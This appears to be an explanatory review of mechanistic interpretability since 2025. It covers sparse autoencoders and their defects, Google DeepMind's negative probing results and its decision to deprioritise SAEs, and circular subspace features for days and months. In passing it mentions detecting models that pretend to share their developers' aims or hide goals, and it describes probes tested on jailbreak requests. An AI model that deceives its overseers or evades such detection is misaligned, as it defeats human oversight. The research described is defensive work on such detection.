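# Proposals since 2025 to replace activation features with mechanisms as the basic units of neural networks

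## What a basic unit of a neural network is supposed to do

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by working out the computation inside it. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are too many to understand all at once, so researchers first choose how to divide the network into parts. Each part should be small enough to understand, and together the parts should explain what the network does. Until 2024, the leading candidates were directions in the network's internal vector spaces, which researchers found with sparse autoencoders. Since 2025, several groups have proposed revising those units or replacing them with pieces of the network's weights.

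*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an analysis that starts from the wrong basic units will fail, however careful the rest of it is. Researchers also lack an agreed standard of success for choosing the units, because the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

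### Activations, weights and layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The list of numbers it has computed at any point along the way is an activation, which depends on the input. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Most weights are entries in matrices, and the layers multiply the activations they receive by these matrices.

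Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer assigns a vector to each token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that lets all the layers communicate but does no processing itself.

Two kinds of layer alternate along the stream. An attention layer moves information between tokens: each of its "heads" takes something from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies what remains by an output matrix:

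$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero (many models use a smoother variant), and $b$ is a fixed offset. The layer's neurons are the entries of the vector that ReLU outputs. Researchers say a layer "reads" a direction when its input matrix responds to that direction, and "writes" a direction when its output matrix adds it to the stream. Because the stream is a sum, multiplying an earlier layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives the direct connection between the two layers, even with many layers in between.

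### From neurons to directions

Neurons were the first candidates for a basic unit, and some of them do respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a "polysemantic" neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are worse candidates, because they have no special standing. We can multiply the vectors in the stream by any invertible matrix $M$, adjust the weights that write to the stream to match, and apply $M^{-1}$ before the weights that read from it. The coordinates change, but the network computes exactly what it did before (leaving aside the rescaling step that real transformers put before each layer). Anything meaningful in the stream therefore has to be a direction or some larger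 structure.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, since the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. But rare features seldom occur together, and a ReLU can filter out much of the faint signal.

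Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network can assign all its probability to the right token a quarter of the time and must otherwise split it evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the four features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, about 0.7, which is lower, so training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron.

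"Feature" here means a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that researchers call features, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit. In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah objects to the loosest usage, which counts any function of the input as a feature. Under that usage, a detector of "car and cat" would be as good a feature as a detector of cars.

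### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and only a few are present at a time, then finding them is a problem that mathematicians already knew as sparse dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple way of attacking it. It takes an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and passes it through a layer of $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two halves as

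$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The first half, the encoder, computes how active each latent is. The function $\sigma$ (often a ReLU) keeps these values from going negative and leaves most of them at zero. The second half, the decoder, has one column per latent, and that column is the latent's direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its activity, plus an offset. Training minimises

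$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on having many latents active, for which Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the latents' activities, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. (Some versions add a third term to revive latents that have stopped activating.)

When an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many combinations of latents could reconstruct the same activation. The sparsity penalty selects one with few active latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron MLP layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons.

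The loss contains only the activation and its reconstruction, with no term for the weights that produced the activation or the weights that use it afterwards. Because the effects on later computation played no part in training, Bricken and colleagues used them as an independent check on the latents. They chose a method as simple as an SAE partly because they worried that a powerful enough algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot extract from its activations.

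### What a good unit should do

There is no official list of requirements, but four demands come up again and again.

People should be able to understand a unit by itself. For Bricken and colleagues, this means that a researcher can say which inputs activate the unit and how changing its value affects later layers, and that the two accounts agree. Automated scores mostly test the account of the inputs, by checking how well a written explanation of a latent matches its activity. A good score is weak evidence that a unit can be understood. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar scores for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing that would need explaining.

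Repeating the search for units should also find the same ones. If two runs on the same activations yield different dictionaries, at least some of each dictionary's contents come from the run rather than the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs have trouble meeting this requirement. Leask and colleagues propose a stricter one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones), and they doubt that larger SAEs will ever produce such a set.

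The units also have to account for the network's behaviour with only a few of them active on any given input. A common test is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. But accuracy alone is not enough. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate. Such a description is also needlessly long, and its parts are polysemantic. The paper uses the information-theoretic principle that the shortest description is the best one, which makes sparsity a criterion for judging the units rather than a convenience.

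The last demand, that a unit should correspond to something the network itself uses, is the hardest to test. Bricken and colleagues did not settle whether networks really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though the appearance of similar latents in different models inclined them towards the first view. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which compactly describe the statistics of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which make the whole chain of cause and effect inside the network as simple as possible. An SAE's loss rewards features of the activations, and a dictionary could do well on the other three demands without containing many features of the model.

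### Representation and computation

Olah's note compares a network's weights to a program's instructions and its activations to the contents of the computer's memory. By this analogy, the activations hold what the network represents, and the weights determine what it computes. A small example, which builds on one that Leask and colleagues and the Apollo post both use, shows how different the two can be.

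Suppose a network takes coloured shapes as input, and one of its layers has an activation with two entries. The first is +1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The four kinds of object give four points, the corners of a square. An SAE can describe them with four latents, one for each corner, or with the latents "blue", "red", "square" and "circle". The sparsity penalty favours one latent per corner, because then each input activates only one latent instead of two.

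Two networks can share this layer and differ in the next. In the first network, the next layer has one neuron that computes ReLU(h₁) and another that computes ReLU(h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries. One neuron responds to anything blue and the other to any square, so colour and shape are separate variables. In the second network, the next layer has a single neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is 1 for a blue square and 0 for everything else, so "blue square" is a unit in its own right. The activations in the shared layer are identical, so an SAE trained on them cannot distinguish the two networks. Its "blue square" latent describes the second network's computation correctly but not the first's.

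Different weights can also produce the same activations. Suppose the network receives the colour twice, once from a picture (x₁) and once from a caption (x₂), with blue as +1 and red as −1, and the caption is correct in all the data. Then weights that compute h₁ = x₁, weights that compute h₁ = x₂ and weights that average the two all produce the same activation on every input. From these activations, a researcher can tell that the "blue" direction is active, but not which weights made it active. If the three networks are given a blue shape with the caption "red", h₁ is +1 in the first, −1 in the second and 0 in the third.

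Computation also leaves by-products in the activations. The Apollo post imagines an MLP layer that uses ten neurons to approximate x². The output matrix reads only one direction in that ten-dimensional space, the one along which the neurons add up to roughly x², and the other nine are by-products. All ten dimensions contain structured activity, and nothing in an SAE's training singles out the one that the output matrix reads. A quick look at the output matrix is enough to find that direction in a toy network, but not in a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions in overlapping subspaces.

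These cases are constructed, and the word "may" in the post's title makes its claim tentative. Commenters raised several objections. One was that researchers can intervene on a direction and see whether the output changes, which does give evidence that the network uses it. Another was that the choice between "blue square" and "blue" plus "square" hardly matters, since anyone who wants the influence of blue can add up the latents for blue squares and blue circles. Apollo's side replied that this defence would work equally well for raw neurons, which also contain all the information in some arrangement and which everybody agrees are the wrong units. That reply seems right if the goal is to reverse-engineer the network, but the choice of units matters less to someone who only wants to detect when a certain concept is present.

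Olah nonetheless gives an argument for starting with activations. A weight makes sense only through the activations it connects, just as a line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. One commenter on the Apollo post applied the point to safety, arguing that a full account of the weights that separate A from B is of little use until somebody says what A and B are. So a proposal that starts from the weights still needs an explanation of what its units represent.

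### Three ways to revise the unit

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a core working assumption of the field, though not a universal one, is that features are the fundamental components of neural networks. Two of the three main proposals to revise the basic unit keep that assumption.

One approach still divides up activations, but a unit can be a plane or a larger subspace, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses only single directions. The standard example is the days of the week, which a language model can represent as points on a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions.

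A transcoder predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. Each transcoder latent therefore pairs a pattern in the input with an effect on the output, which captures part of the computation. In the coloured-shapes example, a transcoder trained across the following layer would have different outputs to predict in the two networks. However, a transcoder still learns from examples of activations, and these would be identical for the three networks with the captions.

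The remaining proposal divides the network's weights into parameter components that must sum to the original weights. In the caption case, this requirement rules out describing a network that reads the caption as one that reads the picture. Of the three proposals, this is the only one that gives up activation features as the basic unit. It also introduces a new problem, because a set of weights can be written as a sum in countless ways and the method needs a criterion for choosing one.

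## Evidence against dictionary latents and the 2025 decision to work less on them

Most of the evidence against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came out between September 2024 and March 2025. It supports two complaints. The first is that SAEs fail as an ontology, because their latents are not the parts the network computes with. The second is that SAEs fail as a tool, because researchers can detect or change things in a model better and with fewer resources without them. An SAE could have either fault without the other. Customer segments are useful to market researchers even though nobody believes they are real kinds of people, and a network's true units might not help anyone build a classifier.

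### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting was an early warning. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found "starts with L" divided between a latent for capitals and a latent for lower case. They do not think this matters much in practice, since anyone can identify both halves and use them together. It is more awkward for the ontology, because the number of units then depends on a dictionary size that the researcher picks. (Some splitting may have a geometrical cause, if the SAE is covering a continuous curve or surface with many separate directions.)

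Chanin and colleagues' main finding is a more problematic form of feature splitting, which they call feature absorption. A latent appears to track a general property, such as "starts with S", but it stays off for certain words that have the property because latents for those specific words encode it instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, $d_1$ and $d_2$. On the word "short", the activation is $d_1 + d_2$. Two separate latents can rebuild it with an activity of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. But the SAE can also give its "short" latent the combined direction $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and leave the "starts with S" latent off. The "short" latent then rebuilds the activation alone with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training favours this arrangement because it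 lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse.

To check that the hierarchy causes this, Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four features with directions at right angles. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rare features appear only alongside the common one, still 5% of the time. The common feature's latent now stayed off whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along a mixture of the two directions. The other two latents still recovered their features perfectly.

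The same thing happens in language models. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One of those SAEs has a latent that detects words starting with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect), but it does not activate on "short", where a latent for that specific word activates instead. Chanin and colleagues compared both latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to recognise words starting with S. The "short" latent's direction overlaps with the probe's direction about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

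The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent affected the answer far more than switching off any other. Once they had removed the part of that latent that lay along the probe's direction, switching it off made no significant difference. So the model uses a "starts with S" direction for this word, but the SAE includes that direction in the "short" latent instead of representing it with the latent for words that start with S.

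Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates. Their metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token. All of their evidence from real models concerns spelling, but absorption requires only that concepts form a hierarchy, and it is hard to think of a subject where they do not. For safety work, the worry is that a latent may seem to detect deception but miss some cases. People usually interpret a latent by looking at text where it is active, which does not show them the text where it should have been active but was not.

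### Different dictionaries from the same network

Two studies tested how much an SAE's latents depend on dictionary size and random initialization.

Leask and colleagues took eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. They could predict fairly well which would happen from the cosine similarity between the added latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). Latents with a similarity below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction.

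By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest, so the smallest SAE's dictionary is incomplete. One of these latents activates on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues also tested pairs of larger SAEs, up to 12,288 latents, and in each pair the larger SAE had latents with no counterpart in the smaller one.

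Many latents in the larger dictionaries look like compounds, which suggests that these dictionaries are not converging on a full list of simple parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents, on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152. The meta-SAE used about four of its latents to rebuild each direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To test whether such divisions made sense in general, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the pieces and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size as the meta-SAE, so the larger dictionary's latents were partly recombinations of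 what a smaller one already contained.

The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the latent directions, so much of the "Einstein" latent may not consist of "German", "scientific" or "famous". The meta-SAE is also itself an SAE, and writing a direction as a sum of interpretable pieces does not show that the network uses those pieces separately, just as an SAE's "blue square" latent does not show that the network uses blue squares. These objections do little to support the original dictionary, however, because the method gives "Einstein" as a unit at one dictionary size and its ingredients at another, and does not establish which the network uses. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing whatever size suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

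In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because latents have no fixed order, the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other and makes the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

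The share of latents found in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained with different seeds. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

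The amount of overlap depends on the kind of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement, using smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design with a penalty on total activity. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design than with the newer TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries decreased it, which counts against the hope that scale would uncover the true list of features.

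A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the disagreement between seeds is less arbitrary than it seemed. It estimated, for each latent, the chance that a similar one would reappear in a new run. Across several models and SAE designs, the stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of surface form. In a synthetic model with a known ground truth, SAEs with different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different directions. So a latent that vanishes with a new seed may still reflect real structure in the network that spans more than one direction. This counts against using individual latents as units, but is fairly encouraging for proposals to use subspaces instead.

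### Probing and steering against simple baselines

Arguments about a language model's basic units are hard to settle because nobody has a list of its true features to compare with. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by testing whether SAEs improve performance at a practical job, probing. They gathered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

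An ordinary probe uses the whole activation. For the SAE version, the researchers passed the activation through the SAE and trained a classifier on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. If the latents correspond to real concepts, this classifier should be less easily misled by poor data. The researchers therefore tested very small training sets (down to two examples), imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data, as well as standard conditions.

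If researchers try enough variants of a method, one will do best somewhere by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each task, then compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the options. The other options were five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. In standard conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and results were slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training sets were small or classes were imbalanced. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or test data differs from training data, so for those conditions the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average.

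In one test, a single latent identified almost perfectly which English sentences contained the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. The latent failed as a general detector of living rooms, but the network might well have a separate English-language feature at that layer, in which case the latent would still be a good unit.

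SAEs seemed at first to help with finding faults in datasets. In a task that asked whether a human or ChatGPT had written a text, one of the best latents responded to punctuation, and the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. But when the researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. A stronger baseline also weakened an earlier claim that SAE probes do better when they pool information from the whole prompt. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Pooling raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baseline also pooled across tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, describes a repeated pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the team had looked hard for a good baseline.

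SAEs did have some success. Many of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are wrong, and on the mislabelled examples a single latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues present their study as one careful test, not a case against SAEs in general. They also note that even the network's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

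Steering is a more direct test of cause and effect. The experimenter adds a direction to the activations while the model writes and sees whether the text changes as intended. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at both steering and detecting concepts, in two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The 500 concepts for each task came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, which should have favored SAEs. The supervised methods got 144 examples per concept, written by a language model.

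A second language model gave the steered text three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The final score was their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them made it zero, and a method could not score well by making the model repeat the concept regardless of the question. SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the best methods included a very simple one, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it and uses the difference as a direction.

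That result has not held up completely. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and describe the latents. On the same benchmark, SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. The original failure seems to have come partly from poorly chosen or poorly described latents, and the dictionaries seem to have contained better steering directions than the ones Wu and colleagues used. But this method needs labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they could find concepts without it.

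### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs. In an earlier progress update, the team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team would work less on SAEs in an update called *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

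The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious problems, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with an added jailbreak (text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse). They expected a classifier on a few SAE latents to pick out the relevant concepts and to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation and can more easily learn accidental patterns.

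The training set combined harmful requests from a safety benchmark with harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request only to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The out-of-distribution test used different datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new kinds of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850. All the activations came from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, mostly at layer 20.

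The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new examples from the same distribution, but it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. Compared with probes on the real activation, their AUC was about 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower out of distribution. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information that the dense probe relied on in unfamiliar cases, which seems to explain part of the problem.

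The Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on conversations written by the chat model, so Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs entirely on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones. Both methods helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half of the gap to the dense probe. Resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, to free them for new concepts, made no clear difference to the probes, and neither did adding the probing data to the fine-tuning mix.

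The update also addresses latents that activate on a large share of all tokens and often make no sense. The usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so it penalizes one latent that fires on half of all tokens and another that never fires the same as two that each fire on a quarter. Adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse, but the team was unsure whether the result was better overall.

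Smith and colleagues noticed that the usual interpretability score can easily be misleading. An SAE could assign most of its latents to particular pairs of words and do all of its reconstruction with a few hundred or thousand unintelligible ones, yet still have an excellent average score over all latents. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often the latent fires.

SAEs did help clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and other giveaways before running the comparison. That helped the dense probe too, so the final scores somewhat understate what SAEs contributed.

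The team says that the probing results alone would not have changed its plans. It also considered failures that other groups had reported in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, known defects such as absorption, and the scarcity of clear successes. It decided on "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", though SAEs would "remain a tool in our toolkit". The team speculates that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and it is also pessimistic about related methods, including transcoders, which it calls "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon".

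But Smith and colleagues also wrote that they "are not committing to giving up on SAEs". They still wanted to use SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour in models. They thought other researchers should spend less effort on small gains in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding and fixing the known defects. They were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, whose modified training loss seemed to have reduced absorption substantially. The team planned to study what changes between two versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

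### A dispute over what the test measured

In the discussion under the update, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to how the team framed its results. He would not expect a classifier on a few SAE latents to generalise much better than a dense probe, even if the SAE divided activations perfectly into human concepts with nothing missing. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He considered this hypothesis interesting and possibly false, but not really about SAEs.

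He has a good point. A dense probe can combine many weak clues, and it may lose little when a few stop working. Smith and colleagues concede something similar in the update, saying they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe out of distribution. They list several possible explanations for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even for a perfect SAE. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case making a classifier sparse would not favor the real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once.

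A member of the team replied to Marks that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. Slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap meant that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the network has no such concept or because the SAE was bad at finding it. They added that if SAEs are justified by their usefulness, losing to a linear probe on an important task counts against them whatever the reason.

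Both sides can be right, because Marks's objection concerns SAEs as an ontology and the team was mostly judging them as a tool. The sparse probes are good evidence that SAEs were the wrong tool for this task, but weak evidence about the network's units. The reconstruction experiment is better evidence about the units, since it shows that the dictionary left out something present in the activations. But nobody showed that the network uses what was missing. Absorption and the dependence on size and seed are much stronger evidence against SAEs as an ontology, and Marks agrees that such defects should lower people's opinion of SAEs in particular. When an obvious baseline that uses no interpretability beats an SAE, he would conclude more broadly that interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task. He counts a linear probe as such a baseline if the researcher uses it only as a classifier.

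Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had learned to use gender as a shortcut. They found the latents related to gender and removed them, without needing any data in which gender did not predict profession. He admits that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which makes the demonstration less impressive. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

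Participants disagreed less about what SAEs are. One described them as an unsupervised method, like clustering, that is useful for suggesting hypotheses but unlikely to reveal the "true representational directions" of a model. Marks said he had always treated them that way. He accepted that people who had wanted a complete and accurate inventory of a model's features, to check for dangerous ones, had more reason to be disappointed.

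### After the update

By late 2025, the change at Google DeepMind extended well beyond SAEs. In a new strategy statement, the interpretability team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It was disappointed with its own and others' progress on the ambitious work, and it thought that most existing techniques worked poorly with large models, long chains of reasoning and models that act on their own. Under the new strategy, each project should have a concrete task on which the researchers can measure success, such as discovering the hidden goal of a specially trained model. They should start with the simplest methods, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated ones only when those fail.

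None of this is evidence for another kind of unit. If the aim is to do well on a measurable task with the simplest available method, a researcher may not need to know the network's basic units, and a weight decomposition would have to beat the same simple baselines as an SAE. The company also continued to supply dictionaries to other researchers, later releasing Gemma Scope 2, which contains both SAEs and transcoders.

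The documented decision to deprioritise SAEs was made by this one team at Google DeepMind, and was not a collective judgement of the leading AI companies. Anthropic published its work on cross-layer transcoders in the same week as the March update, and a participant in the discussion who shared most of the team's doubts about SAEs said they really liked that work.

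## Multidimensional subspaces as units

Allowing a unit to have several dimensions is the mildest of the three revisions. The standard example is the circular representation of the days of the week, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They also found a similar circle for the months and specified precisely when a feature needs more than one dimension.

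### When a feature does not come apart

Any points in a plane have two coordinates, so a two-dimensional plot does not show that a feature is two-dimensional. It might be two separate features that a researcher has plotted together. Engels and colleagues therefore defined what it means for a feature to come apart. For them, a feature is a function that gives a vector of numbers for each input on which it is active. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, the vector divides into two parts $a$ and $b$ whose joint distribution has one of two forms:

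$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

In the first form, the parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. In the second, the inputs fall into two separate sets. In one set, which contains a fraction $w$ of the inputs, $b$ is always zero and only $a$ varies. Dog breeds would fit this form if each breed had its own direction, because no dog belongs to two breeds. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift gives it either form.

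A continuous circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are not independent, since one narrows the other down to two values, and because no straight line contains more than two of its points. Seven exact points on a circle are harder to classify. A line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data, which the second formula, read literally, would count as a mixture.

In practice, Engels and colleagues use graded scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts across all rotations, and the mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a narrow band. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. The researchers acknowledge two limitations of this approach. It makes irreducibility a matter of degree, and both scores describe the statistics of the activations, not what the network does with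 them.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for candidate subspaces, even though each latent has only one direction. They reasoned that an SAE trained to keep few latents active would cover a plane with many latents pointing to different parts of it, and that neighbouring latents would have similar directions. So they grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most.

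In GPT-2 Small, three groups formed circles, with the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score that combines the two indices. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The search turned up few other interpretable features, and the researchers do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

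To test whether models use the circles, they wrote 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 and 10, so a model can have a circle in its activations and still be unable to calculate with it.

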